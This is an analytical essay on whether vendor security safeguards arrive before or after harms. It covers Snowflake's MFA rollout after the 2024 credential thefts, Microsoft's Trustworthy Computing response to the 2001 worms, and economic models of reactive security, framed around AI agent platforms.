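# Do safeguards built on request arrive in time? Software security history and AI agent platforms

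## How to tell whether a safeguard came before or after a harm

AI infrastructure vendors are the firms and projects that supply the chips, cloud hosting, model access, agent platforms and connection protocols that other organisations use to build and run AI. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending email or changing a database. An agent platform is a product customers use to build, run and manage agents. A connection protocol is a shared set of rules for connecting a model to outside tools and data. One example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024.

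These vendors seldom deal with the people whom a failure would hurt. They sell to companies that hold records on customers, patients and staff, so a single setting in a vendor's product can affect a great many people. Snowflake, for example, hosts other firms' databases and now markets its service as an "AI Data Cloud". In the spring of 2024, a small group of thieves logged in to its customers' accounts with stolen passwords. Google's security firm Mandiant said up to 165 organisations were at risk, as CyberScoop reported in *As many as 165 companies ‘potentially exposed’ in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says*. Ticketmaster and the bank Santander were among them, and hundreds of millions of people may have been affected.

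A vendor can add a safeguard because someone asks for it or because its own staff foresee a problem. Waiting for requests avoids spending money on dangers that never arrive, but customers may learn what to ask for only after the damage is done. Makers of operating systems, browsers and cloud services faced this choice long before AI agents existed, and their record is the best evidence of how it tends to turn out.

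### Who asked, and when the safeguard came

Who triggered a safeguard is a separate question from whether it came before or after the harm. A vendor builds a demand-triggered safeguard because customers, regulators, courts or insurers asked for it. It builds an anticipatory safeguard on its own forecast of harm, before anyone outside requires it. Demand-triggered safeguards often come after the harm and anticipatory ones before it, but a regulator can ask before anyone is hurt, and a vendor can act unprompted years after the first victim. Vendors of login and data services provide examples of all four combinations.

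Demand for safeguards can come before a harm. US rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) require safeguards for electronic patient records. Snowflake (2016) announced in April of that year that customers subject to those rules could keep such records on its service. The first known thefts from its customers came eight years later.

Demand for a safeguard can also come after the harm. After the thefts, Snowflake signed a voluntary "Secure by Design" pledge run by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. It then announced a stronger login as the default for new accounts and described the change as in line with CISA's principles.

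Snowflake may be an example of a vendor that acted early and without being asked. It encrypted all customer data by default, at no extra cost, and in the same April 2016 announcement described this as its own design "from the start". But a press release is weak evidence of motive, and in this one Snowflake also mentioned that security had become a central concern for buyers.

Microsoft acted on its own judgement, but after the harm had begun. From 1 February 2027, administrators will no longer be able to log in to Entra ID, its identity service, with codes sent by text message, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft is killing off SMS authentication codes* (2026). Microsoft (2026) explains that companies adopting AI at scale need logins that resist phishing, which tricks people into handing over their credentials. Phishing had already been claiming victims for many years, and Microsoft predicts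 more of it, made worse by AI.

Dates usually show whether a safeguard came before or after a harm. It is harder to establish what prompted it, because most accounts of a vendor's reasons come from the vendor, and a vendor can face several kinds of pressure in the same month.

### The dates to record

Six dates describe the course of a harm and its safeguard. The first is usually when someone describes the hazard. A demonstrated attack may follow, which proves that the harm is possible but has no real victim. A realised harm is one in which a real party suffers a loss. The other three dates mark stages that the safeguard can pass through. It is optional when people have to switch it on, default when it is on unless someone switches it off, and compulsory when nobody can switch it off.

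The lag of a safeguard is a subtraction:

lag = date the safeguard arrived − date of the first known realised harm

The lag is positive if the harm came first and negative if the safeguard did. Each stage has its own lag, so one safeguard can have three lags. The dates of the description and the demonstration aren't used to calculate the lag, but they show how much warning the vendor had. Two vendors can have the same six-month lag but very different amounts of warning, for example if researchers had shown only one of them a working attack five years earlier.

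Investigators may find an earlier victim, which moves the date of the first known harm back and lengthens the lag. A revised harm date can shorten the lag only if an earlier report turns out to be false. Any lag is therefore best read as a minimum, and a slightly negative one, where the safeguard seems to have come first, could become positive.

### The measure applied to Snowflake

The safeguard in this case is multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. The thieves had only passwords, which they got from infostealers, malicious programs that copied saved logins from infected computers belonging to customers or their contractors. Nobody had broken into Snowflake's own systems. Some of the passwords had leaked as early as November 2020 and still worked, according to TechRepublic's *Snowflake Users Targeted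 for Data Theft and Extortion*, and at least 79.7% of the accounts the thieves used had a history of leaked credentials. Those accounts did not require MFA, Mandiant told TechTarget.

The hazard was already known in 2016, when Snowflake's announcement recommended MFA as a defence against brute-force attacks, in which an intruder guesses passwords by machine. Dating a demonstrated attack isn't useful here, because logging in with someone else's password needs no proof of concept.

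Mandiant's earliest trace of the group's activity is from 14 April 2024, and five days later the firm was investigating stolen data, CyberScoop reported. The first theft very probably happened that week, so 14 April is the starting date used below for the first realised harm. Snowflake said that it became aware of the activity on 23 May and disclosed it on 30 May, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The first customer data went on sale on a criminal forum on 24 May. The thieves extorted more than $2 million from the affected companies, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Unpacking the 2024 Snowflake Data Breach*.

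Until that summer, individual users had to enrol themselves in MFA, Cybersecurity Dive noted. A company's administrator had no switch to require it for everyone. Snowflake's *July 01-03, 2024 — 8.24 Release Notes* (2024) list that switch, and the company publicised it on 9 July. According to Snowflake, users who had not enrolled also began to see a prompt, which they could dismiss for three days at a time. The switch was optional in the sense used here, because each customer still had to decide to turn it on, although SiliconANGLE headlined its report *Snowflake introduces mandatory multifactor authentication following recent cyberattacks* (2024).

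Snowflake's multi-factor authentication (MFA) default for new accounts has two possible start dates. Snowflake announced it for accounts created from October 2024, and the trade press reported that it had begun then. But Snowflake's *2024_08 Bundle (Generally Enabled)* (2024), the release record for the change, shows that it shipped on 7–9 October switched off, for testing. It became active by default between 22 January and 13 February 2025, and administrators lost the ability to opt out that March. The release record is the better guide to what customers' systems did. According to Snowflake, the new policy required human users with passwords to enrol in MFA, but exempted trial accounts and "reader" accounts, which exist for viewing shared data.

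Snowflake took much longer to make MFA compulsory. Late in 2024 it set out a three-phase plan to block all password-only logins, by people and programs, by November 2025, which would have been a lag of about 19 months. By May 2025 the plan had loosened: Snowflake (2025) would enforce MFA first on Snowsight, its web interface, and exempt people who logged in through other tools until March 2026. Snowflake's *Mandatory multi-factor authentication on Snowsight login (Replaced)* records that even the Snowsight rule was later replaced with a new version. Starting 19–23 January 2026, administrators could no longer switch off the replacement (Snowflake, *2025_06 Bundle*, 2025). In October 2025 the company had also moved the end of the final phase from August to October 2026. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* attributes that delay to "direct customer feedback"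 about the complexity of the earlier milestones.

| Stage of MFA at Snowflake | Date | Months after first known activity (14 April 2024) | Months after first data sale (24 May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional, user by user | by 14 April 2016 | −96.0 | −97.3 |
| Optional, administrators can require it | 1–3 July 2024 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Default for new accounts, as announced | from 7 October 2024 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
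| Default for new accounts, by the release record | 22 January–13 February 2025 | 9.3 to 10.0 | 8.0 to 8.7 |
| Compulsory on the web interface | 19–23 January 2026 | 21.2 to 21.3 | 19.9 to 20.0 |
| Compulsory everywhere, as scheduled | August–October 2026 | 27.6 to 30.6 | 26.3 to 29.2 |

The administrators' switch came less than 3 months after the thefts, the default came after 9 to 10 months (6 by the announced date), and the mandatory requirement came after 28 to 31 months.

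The last of these is a schedule, and Snowflake may not have finished it. Keboola's *Action Required* (2026) set a cut-off of 7 to 14 September 2026 for the Snowflake accounts that Keboola, a data-platform company, runs for its own customers, so enforcement was reaching customers on time. But Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* (2026) introduced a "Manage Extension" feature for organisations that need longer, and Snowflake's *Strong Authentication Hub* confirms that a customer's administrator can postpone the enforcement dates. Passwords may well have still worked on some accounts after the end of October. By early December 2026 there was no public confirmation that the block covered everyone.

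At least part of the delay came from practical obstacles rather than indifference. Most logins to Snowflake come from programs, which cannot produce a code from a phone, and the company told Cybersecurity Dive that customers typically need up to a year to move these programs to a stronger login method. Keboola warned that automated jobs still relying on passwords would fail. Still, the episode complicates the idea of a safeguard triggered by demand, because a vendor that waits for requests will receive some for protection and others for delay. Customers had suffered the thefts, and customers also asked for more time before the remedy became compulsory.

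### Three traps in counting

The lag between a harm and a safeguard can be measured only if the harm occurred. A safeguard that works so well that nobody is harmed is therefore missing from any tally that starts from incidents. Catalogues of incidents involving AI agents have this bias, and so does the figure of 165 organisations in the Snowflake case. The thieves targeted accounts without MFA, so the figure leaves out a customer that had turned it on in 2019 and lost nothing. Snowflake declined to tell Cybersecurity Dive how many customers used MFA, so even a rough comparison between protected and unprotected accounts is impossible.

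A partial remedy is to start from a list of safeguards, keep those with no known harm, and record a bound on the lag instead of an exact figure. Suppose a vendor made a safeguard compulsory in January 2025 and no victim is known by December 2026. If a first victim appears later, the lag will be below −23 months. However, the bound does not show why no harm occurred. The safeguard may have worked perfectly, or the danger may never have been real. Distinguishing between these explanations requires other evidence, such as failed attempts or losses at a similar product that lacked the safeguard.

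Whether a safeguard came before or after a harm can also depend on whether "the harm" means the first victim or the main wave. At Snowflake the two are close together. Counting from the first sale of data instead of the first known activity halves the lag of the administrators' switch but barely changes the lag of compulsion. In other cases, the choice can reverse the answer. If a harm has one victim in the first year and thousands in the fifth, a safeguard introduced in the third year comes two years after the first victim but two years before the main wave. Most of the damage occurs in the main wave, so a safeguard that precedes it may spare nearly everyone. But the start of a wave is open to dispute, while the first known victim is a definite event from which the vendor could have learned that the danger was real. Lag is therefore measured here from the first victim, and the date of the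 main wave should appear beside it wherever using that date would change the sign of the lag.

How broadly the harm is defined raises the same difficulty. Criminals had been using stolen passwords against other online services long before 2024. If the harm is data theft by stolen password in general, the starting date moves back by years and every figure in the table grows. Limiting the harm to theft from the vendor's own customers gives smaller figures, which favor the vendor.

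Finally, a safeguard can exist for years and protect hardly anyone. Snowflake announced MFA in 2016, eight years before the thefts, so its lag measured from the announcement is −96 months. The thieves still found plenty of accounts without MFA, some with passwords that nobody had changed in four years. A negative lag for an optional safeguard shows only that customers could have protected themselves, not how many did. A vendor can be sure that all its customers use a safeguard only when it requires them to.

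## Microsoft before and after the worms of 2001

In the 1990s Microsoft shipped its software and then repaired the security flaws that outsiders found. The habit dated from a time when attacks on software were mostly theoretical. According to Lipner (2010), in *The Security Development Lifecycle*, researchers had shown that attacks could work, but there were no real examples, and people assumed nobody would try. Steve Lipner ran Microsoft's security response team, which had two members when he took it over in the late 1990s. By then the internet had connected personal computers to strangers and researchers were publishing flaws to build their reputations, but Microsoft still fixed each problem as it came in.

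The response team had little standing. Christopher Budd, who joined it in April 2001, recalled in BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012) that the team belonged to the marketing organisation for Windows Server. Product teams resisted fixes so often that Budd and his colleagues kept a list of the usual excuses, such as that nobody would find a flaw because nobody had found it yet. Microsoft still issued 100 security bulletins in 2000, according to Enterprise Systems Journal's *Nearly One Year Later Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003). Selling software before fixing its flaws got features out quickly, but a fix protected only the customers who installed it.

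Some employees wanted to find flaws before release. In early 2000 they formed the Secure Windows Initiative, which at first assigned three managers to review all of Windows. Lipner later called that "completely naive", and the group turned to training developers instead. It taught more than 3,000 of them in a year, according to *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* (Howard, 2000), which is dated January 2000 but mentions events of 2001. The group thought it had done better with Windows XP, released in October 2001. Within weeks, the security firm eEye reported a critical flaw in XP that a worm could have used.

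### Two worms, a memo and a halt

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Code Red, which appeared around 13 July 2001, spread through a buffer overrun in Internet Information Server (IIS), Microsoft's web server. IIS accepted more data than its reserved memory could hold, and the excess could overwrite nearby memory and make the computer run an intruder's instructions. Code Red infected more than 300,000 computers in two weeks, including some at the US Departments of Defense and Justice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software*. Nimda began to spread on the morning of 18 September, according to *Nimda Worm*, a message Ahmad (2001) sent to a security mailing list that day. Like Code Red, it used flaws in IIS, but it also spread by email and through infected websites.

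Microsoft had already published the patches that would have stopped most of this. That autumn, it told customers in notices now collected in its *Security Headlines Archive* that up-to-date systems were at little risk from Nimda, and that a patch almost a year old would block a lesser worm, Code Blue. On 13 September, two months after Code Red and five days before Nimda, it had also released the IIS Lockdown Tool for securing a web server quickly, though the tool helped only the administrators who ran it.

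Within a week of Nimda, the analyst firm Gartner advised companies hit by both worms to look immediately for an alternative to IIS, Microsoft's web server. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner* (2001), the firm's analyst John Pescatore complained that patches for IIS arrived "almost weekly". He argued that the constant patching made the product more expensive to own. *Get Secure, Stay Secure* (Cherry, 2001) reports that the Windows division reviewed its security programs and held conference calls with key customers in late September and early October.

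The first team to stop work was the smaller one building .NET, Microsoft's new programming framework. In October 2001 its developers showed some security bugs to Michael Howard of the Secure Windows Initiative. The bugs were serious enough that the team paused development to look for more, Howard recalled in a collection of memories that Microsoft published in 2022. Lipner's group copied the idea for Windows and in December had senior approval for a schedule, he said in a 2002 interview with CODE Magazine. Also in December, Howard spent two hours explaining security flaws to Bill Gates, the company's chairman.

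On 15 January 2002, Gates wrote to every full-time employee that when features and security conflicted, "we need to choose security". He gave Outlook's new protection against email viruses as a good example. A reporter countered in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) that Microsoft had made that change only after years of public humiliation. Cherry (2002) noted in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* that the memo began Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but the first to cover all its products.

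In the last week of January, about four people trained 8,500 Windows staff, repeatedly filling a 950-seat room. Work on new features stopped on 1 February. *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (Route Fifty, 2014) reports that Microsoft's privacy chief announced a one-month moratorium on new code, but the Windows review ran until the end of March. *Windows Server 2003 Gets First Patch* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2003) reported that Microsoft put the cost of the review for Windows Server 2003 at $200 million and that the work delayed the product by about a year. Windows Server 2003 came out on 24 April 2003, 21 months after Code Red.

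These "security pushes" squeezed work that Lipner thought developers should do throughout a project into a few weeks. Two more worms, Slammer in January 2003 and Blaster that August, strengthened the case. In 2004 Lipner's team asked the company's leaders to make a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle, compulsory for nearly all products. Lipner recalled in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, ended the discussion early and agreed. The rule took effect on 1 July 2004, almost three years after Code Red.

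### What each step of the Lifecycle catches

Lipner and Howard (2005) explain in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* that the Lifecycle adds checks to each phase of ordinary software development. Threat modelling comes first, while the product is still being designed. For each component, the team lists what the software must protect, how someone could reach it and what could go wrong, then chooses countermeasures.

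This catches design mistakes, which can remain even when programmers write every line as they intended. Howard's example in *Trustworthy Computing* is a buffer overrun in the Windows service that looks up internet addresses. The overrun was a coding error, but the design made it far more dangerous by letting anonymous users on the network reach code that should have been open only to administrators.

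Designers also try to shrink the "attack surface", the part of a program exposed to outsiders. They switch off features that few people need and give the rest fewer privileges. The flaws in the code remain, but fewer intruders can reach them, and those who do can cause less damage.

Once programmers start writing code, Microsoft's scanning tools, PREfix and PREfast, check it without running it. They look for known types of error, including buffer overruns, numbers too large for the space reserved for them, and variables used before they have a value. Fuzzing tools feed malformed files and network messages to a running program. They often find input-handling errors that the scanners miss, but engineers have to set them up for each file format and protocol. Developers also read the code themselves to find errors that no tool detects. Howard advised starting with the oldest code, because the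 programmers who wrote it had faced different threats and mostly knew little about security.

Two to six months before a product is complete, a central security team carries out a Final Security Review, mainly to judge whether the product is ready. The reviewers re-examine bugs that the product team dismissed as harmless, check whether newly reported attacks on similar software would work, and, for major releases, try to break in. If the break-in tests reveal many flaws, an earlier step has failed, and Lipner and Howard want the product team to return to that step instead of just fixing what the testers found.

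Microsoft's security staff considered threat modelling the most valuable step. They acknowledged that bug counts understate its value because the counts leave out the flaws it prevents.

### Fewer bulletins, for several possible reasons

Microsoft measured the results by counting security bulletins. Howard gave these figures in a spring 2004 post for Microsoft:

| Products compared | Period | Bulletins before | Bulletins after |
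|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 (critical and important bulletins only) | First 320 days on the market | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 15 months each | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000, before and after Service Pack 3 | 21 months each | 7 | 1 |

Lipner and Howard repeated the comparisons in 2005 over somewhat different periods and again reported improvements. They added that IIS 6, the new version of the web server Code Red had attacked, had needed one security bulletin in two years, for a component that was not installed by default.

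The size of the drop depends on who counted the bulletins. Information Age's *Windows Server 2003 security questioned* reported that Joe Wilcox, an analyst at Jupiter Research, found 28 for the older Windows and 15 for the newer. That is a 46% drop, compared with 78% in Microsoft's figures. Microsoft had changed its severity scale between the two products, but Howard replied in Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) that staff had re-rated the older bulletins under the new rules. Over two and a half years, the drop in Microsoft's count narrowed to 41%, with 69 bulletins for Windows 2000 Server and 41 for its successor, according to figures from the New York Times in *Counting Vulnerabilities* (2005).

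Bulletins are also a poor measure of how many flaws a company's software has. One that Microsoft issued in 2004 covered at least nine, so a company can publish fewer bulletins without having fewer flaws. Safer default settings can also lower the count. Redmond Channel Partner described a flaw that Microsoft rated only "moderate" on Windows Server 2003 because a protective setting was on by default. The setting benefited customers but didn't improve the code, and a count of critical and important bulletins would leave the flaw out.

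Even a perfect count would not show that the new process caused the fall. Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 were different products and faced different attackers in different years. The SQL Server and Exchange figures each cover the same product at two times, but by the later one outsiders may already have found the easier flaws or moved on to newer targets. Microsoft's total across all products fell from 100 bulletins in 2000 to 60 in 2001, before the company halted development, and then rose to 72 in 2002.

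Microsoft also missed at least one very serious flaw during the halt. In July 2003 it patched a critical buffer overrun in the part of Windows that handles requests from other computers, and a patch list from the software firm GFI includes Windows Server 2003 among the affected products. Blaster used this flaw the following month to spread through Windows 2000 and XP. The code reviews and scanning tools were supposed to catch this type of error.

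Lipner and Howard called it "premature" to make conclusive claims, but they also described the process as effective. In *How Do They Do It?*, Howard put the reduction in security defects at 50 to 60 percent. Both men helped run the programme. The reviews probably removed many flaws, since staff found and fixed them by hand, but the bulletin counts cannot show how many attacks this prevented.

### The firewall in Windows XP

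Windows XP included a safeguard, the Internet Connection Firewall, that could have stopped Blaster on most home computers. It blocked the unsolicited incoming connections that Blaster needed to get in. But the firewall was off by default when XP went on sale on 25 October 2001. It could interfere with programs that relied on incoming connections, and the control was deep in the network settings, where few people looked.

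Blaster began spreading on 11 August 2003, and Microsoft told users to turn the firewall on. Almost a year later, on 6 August 2004, Microsoft completed Service Pack 2, a free update that turned on an improved version of the firewall by default. Users could still turn it off.

| Stage of the XP firewall | Date | Months after Blaster (11 August 2003) | Months after Code Red (13 July 2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
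| Optional | 25 October 2001 | −21.5 | 3.4 |
| Default | 6 August 2004 | 11.9 | 36.8 |

Blaster is a better starting point than Code Red, which attacked web servers. Those servers have to accept connections from strangers, so a firewall would have done little for a company running a public website. But Code Red had already shown that a worm could spread quickly through Windows machines whose owners had not installed a patch. Microsoft therefore had two years' warning of the general danger before Blaster, and XP computers had a working firewall for most of that time.

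Changing a default can disrupt ordinary tasks, as Lipner found in 2002. While testing an early build of XP's first service pack, he set up a shared folder to copy his files to another computer, and Windows denied him access. The developers had changed the default so that other computers could read a shared folder but not write to it. Lipner told the story as a success for safer defaults, but a customer with no interest in security might have called the support line. A firewall that was on by default could cause similar trouble on millions of computers.

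### What moved the company

In *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012), Microsoft names Code Red, Nimda and an earlier email virus, ILOVEYOU, as the events that led to Gates's memo. Budd recalled that the two worms pushed the response team to breaking point. Route Fifty reported that during one outbreak, Microsoft bused engineers from their work on the next version of Windows to its call centre to help customers clean their systems.

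Pressure from customers came with the attacks and is hard to separate from them. Howard remembered that the worms made some customers rethink their use of IIS, and Lipner spoke of "a lot of embarrassment and a lot of customer upset", but neither said how many customers left. Customers had been asking for better security before Code Red, without much result. *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) reports that Dan Kusnetzky of the research firm IDC said users had been "loudly complaining" for quite some time and was surprised that Microsoft was only now hearing them. In late 2001 their complaints came with new damage and a prominent analyst's advice to switch to a competitor.

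Employees had also foreseen the problem. Their later recollections may flatter them, but there is independent evidence from the time. *Secure Windows Initiative to Tackle Security Vulnerabilities* (Cherry, 2001), dated July 2001, described both the damage from Code Red and a reform of Microsoft's development practices that was already under way. Because of the worms, these employees gained the authority they had lacked. They already had training material, early threat models and scanning tools, and they could now have thousands of people on Windows work only on security. According to Budd, the memo ended the resistance from product teams.

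The firewall only partly fits this pattern. Microsoft built it before Blaster, which suggests some foresight, but left it off by default until after the worm had spread. Lipner and Howard say little about why the default changed. They report that security changes already planned for Service Pack 2 blocked a significant number of flaws that outsiders later found in older versions of Windows, so not everything in the update was a reaction to a particular attack. The timing makes Blaster the most likely reason for switching the firewall on, but this evidence is circumstantial.

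## Why waiting can pay: economic models and tests

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to act on a technology's dangers. While a technology is new, its makers can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Snowflake's slow move to compulsory MFA after the thefts of 2024 is an example.

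Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that people predict dangers badly. A society that tries to prevent every predicted harm spends heavily on some that never happen and has fewer resources left for harms nobody foresaw. Where prediction is poor, he preferred resilience, meaning the ability to absorb a surprise, repair the damage and learn from it.

Collingridge's argument is strongest when late changes cost a lot, and Wildavsky's when forecasts are unreliable and the first failure does limited damage. Economists who study computer security have since built these conditions into models, and researchers have looked for their effects in the records of American hospitals.

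### Vendors who do not bear the loss

In December 2001, while Microsoft was preparing its halt, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson gave a talk that, as he recalled in *Security Economics*, people sometimes credit with founding the economics of security. The paper behind it, *Why Information Security is Hard*, begins with cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, US banks had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. US banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

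Anderson concluded that problems are likely when the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails. AI infrastructure vendors are often in this position because they control the settings, while their customers and the people in those customers' records bear most of the loss.

This would matter less if buyers could recognise a secure product and pay more for it. Anderson used an example from the economics of used cars to explain why they can't. Suppose a town has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer at most the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on the market and the price falls to $1,000. Software buyers can compare features and prices but can't see hidden flaws, so a vendor that spends more on removing them struggles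 to earn the money back.

One objection is that sellers may not know how secure their products are either. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) calls the result a market for "silver bullets" and cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, however many incidents it had suffered. The survey asked companies about their own defences, so it is only indirect evidence about vendors. But Microsoft released Windows XP without knowing about the critical flaw that eEye found within weeks. If vendors don't know how secure their products are, forcing them to disclose what they know will achieve little until someone pays for testing.

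Anderson also explained why vendors hurry. A software platform becomes more valuable as more people use it, and customers find it expensive to leave, so an early lead can last for years. He wrote that in such a market it is "perfectly rational" to ship a product on Tuesday and get it right by version 3. A platform also needs outside developers to write programs for it, and compulsory security makes their work harder. Anderson gave this as the reason Windows 95 and 98 had little security and developers could easily bypass the access controls in Windows NT. He and Tyler Moore repeated the argument in a 2007 paper, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007). They wrote that software makers by then had better tools and training than ten years earlier but still little incentive to use them. Agent platforms also depend on outside developers, and a compulsory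 approval step could drive some developers to a competitor.

A vendor may prefer to ship software that it knows has flaws. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) modelled a firm that chooses when to release a product and how much to spend on repairing it afterwards. A software firm writes one patch and copies it at almost no cost, whereas a carmaker with a defective model has to repair every car. If a patch costs $1 million to write, that is $100 per customer for a firm with 10,000 customers and $1 for a firm with a million. The 2006 journal version concludes that this gives the firm a reason to release a buggier product early and patch it once the market has grown.

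Early release can still be good for customers. In the model, a monopolist releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, and buyers go without it in the meantime. When two firms compete, the firm whose product customers value more releases it earlier than a monopolist would. That firm's product has more bugs at first, but the firm also invests more in patches.

Microsoft had to rely on customers to install its patches. Vendors of cloud services and agent platforms can repair flaws on their own computers, which makes selling first and fixing later even more attractive to them. But a later repair doesn't help people who have already lost their data, including those who never chose the product and gained nothing from its early release.

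### When nobody knows which flaw to fix

Searching for flaws in advance is also less effective than it sounds. Anderson imagined a version of Windows with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, only 1% of the total, so the attacker's bug is probably not among them. (Anderson put the defender's share at 10%, which would take ten times as much testing, but the conclusion is the same.) He noted that a new compiler, the program that turns source code into a working application, might help the defender by removing a whole class of bugs at once, and that designers might make the critical part of a system small enough to check thoroughly.

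Böhme and Moore (2010) built their "iterated weakest link" model around this uncertainty. A defender owns something valuable that attackers could reach in several ways, each with its own defence. The defender knows what each defence costs, but not how much each attack would cost the attacker. The defender ranks the attacks from cheapest to most expensive, but the ranking may be wrong.

The attacker knows the true cost of each attack. In each round, it carries out the cheapest attack that the defender has not blocked, if the gain exceeds the cost. The defender then sees which weakness the attacker used and can block it before the next round. This continues until no profitable attack remains.

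In the published example, the asset is worth $1 million and each successful attack takes $25,000. The defender expects the cheapest of the 25 possible attacks to cost the attacker $15,000, and each subsequent one to cost $1,000 more. If those estimates are exactly right, the eleventh attack costs $25,000 and brings no profit. The defender buys eleven defences, and nobody attacks.

Böhme and Moore then made the estimates of attack costs less reliable. They compared a defender who must buy every defence at the start with one who can add more later. In the table, an uncertainty of 4 means that true attack costs typically differ from the estimates by about $4,000. The return is the loss avoided minus the security spending, all divided by the spending.

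| Uncertainty | Must buy everything at the start: defences | Rounds with an attack | Return | Can add defences later: defences at the start | Rounds with an attack | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | none | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | none | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

With a little uncertainty, a defender who can wait buys fewer defences and suffers more attacks than one who must decide everything in advance, but gets a much better return by wasting less money on unneeded defences. With more uncertainty, the defender who must decide in advance buys nothing. A defender who can add defences later still finds it worthwhile to buy some at the start, so in this model the ability to react can increase early protection.

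When British banks began to require a PIN for card payments, fraud in shops fell. Criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card present, and did so faster than the banks had expected. Many banks then gave customers devices that check the PIN for online payments.

Böhme and Moore found that uncertainty alone is enough to make waiting sensible, even if the defender pushes no losses onto anyone else. But they counted only the defender's own costs, and warned that governments might still have to act if too little early security harms other people. They also assumed that each attack takes only 2.5% of the asset, so the defender always survives to learn from it.

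Repairs may also become more expensive with time. Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson (2016), in *The Days Before Zero Day*, cite a NASA survey of software costs. In that survey, correcting an error during design costs 5 to 7 times as much as correcting it while the team is still deciding what the software should do. The multiple rises to between 50 and 177 during testing and between 100 and 1,000 once the software is in use. The paper adds design reviews and pre-release tests to the weakest-link model and assumes that the earliest fixes cost a hundredth as much as fixes in operation.

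In Heitzenrater and colleagues' example, a very uncertain defender who did no early work had a return of 25.1%. One review and one test raised it to 34.5%, and eight reviews and 24 tests raised it to 44.6%. With 25 of each, it fell to 42.6%. The advantage of early work comes largely from the costs they used, which describe software errors in general rather than security flaws. They also left out what a vendor loses by releasing late. But they assumed a single installation, and a vendor selling the same product to thousands of customers would gain far more from each early fix.

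In an invented example, a vendor's software has five weaknesses, each of which costs 1 million to fix. Intruders will attack exactly one, but the vendor doesn't know which. Fixing all five now costs 5 million. If the vendor waits, it pays 1 million to fix the weakness that intruders use, plus its own share of the damage. Waiting is therefore cheaper for the vendor as long as its share is under 4 million, however much other people lose.

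If the vendor bears all the damage, its cheapest choice is also the cheapest for everyone together. If it bears only a tenth, it will wait whenever total damage is below 40 million. If the damage is 30 million, for example, waiting costs the vendor 4 million instead of 5 million, while other people lose 27 million.

The thresholds move if the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Vendor waits if its own loss is below | If it bears a tenth, it waits if total damage is below |
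|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 million | 40 million |
| A fix after the attack costs 3 million instead of 1 million | 2 million | 20 million |
| There is an even chance that no attack ever comes | 9 million | 90 million |

Better forecasting would help in all these cases. A vendor that knew an attack was coming, and which weakness intruders would choose, could prevent the damage by spending 1 million on a fix. Fixing the weakness after the attack would cost at least as much, so acting first would be cheaper even if the vendor bore only a tenth of the damage. But if the vendor could get away with never fixing the weakness, it would not spend 1 million to avoid damage that cost it only half a million.

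### How a defender can learn from attacks

In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) asked how well a defender could do by responding only to past attacks. Their defender starts with no knowledge of the system's weaknesses and discovers each one when an attacker uses it. The attacker knows exactly how the defender has spent its budget.

Barth and colleagues represent the system as an attack graph. Each point is a state, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each line between points, called an edge, is a step the attacker can take. An attack is a path along the edges, and the attacker collects a reward at each point on the way. The defender divides a fixed budget among the edges. The attacker's cost of crossing an edge is the budget on that edge divided by its attack surface, a measure of how hard the edge is to defend. They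 compare this to blocking a hallway with bricks, because a wider hallway needs more bricks for a wall of the same height.

Their simplest example is a data centre with two edges, one from the internet to a web server and one from the web server to a database. The database is more valuable, but the web server is harder to defend. They measure a defence by the attacker's return, which is total reward divided by total cost. The best defence puts half the budget on each edge and limits the return to 1. If the defender puts everything on the web server, the return rises to 5 because the database is unprotected. If the defender puts everything on the database, the attacker can take the web server at no cost.

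These results fit a budget of 18, with an attack surface of 9 and a reward of 1 for the web server, and an attack surface of 1 and a reward of 9 for the database. If the defender spends half the budget on each edge, reaching the web server costs the attacker 9 ÷ 9 = 1 and pays 1. Going on to the database costs another 9 ÷ 1 = 9 and pays another 9, so the ratio of reward to cost is 1 whether the attacker stops at the web server or continues.

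The defender does not need to know the rewards to find this division. It gives each edge a weight and divides the budget in proportion to the weights. After every attack, it updates the weight of each edge the attacker used:

new weight = old weight × (1/β)^(1/attack surface)
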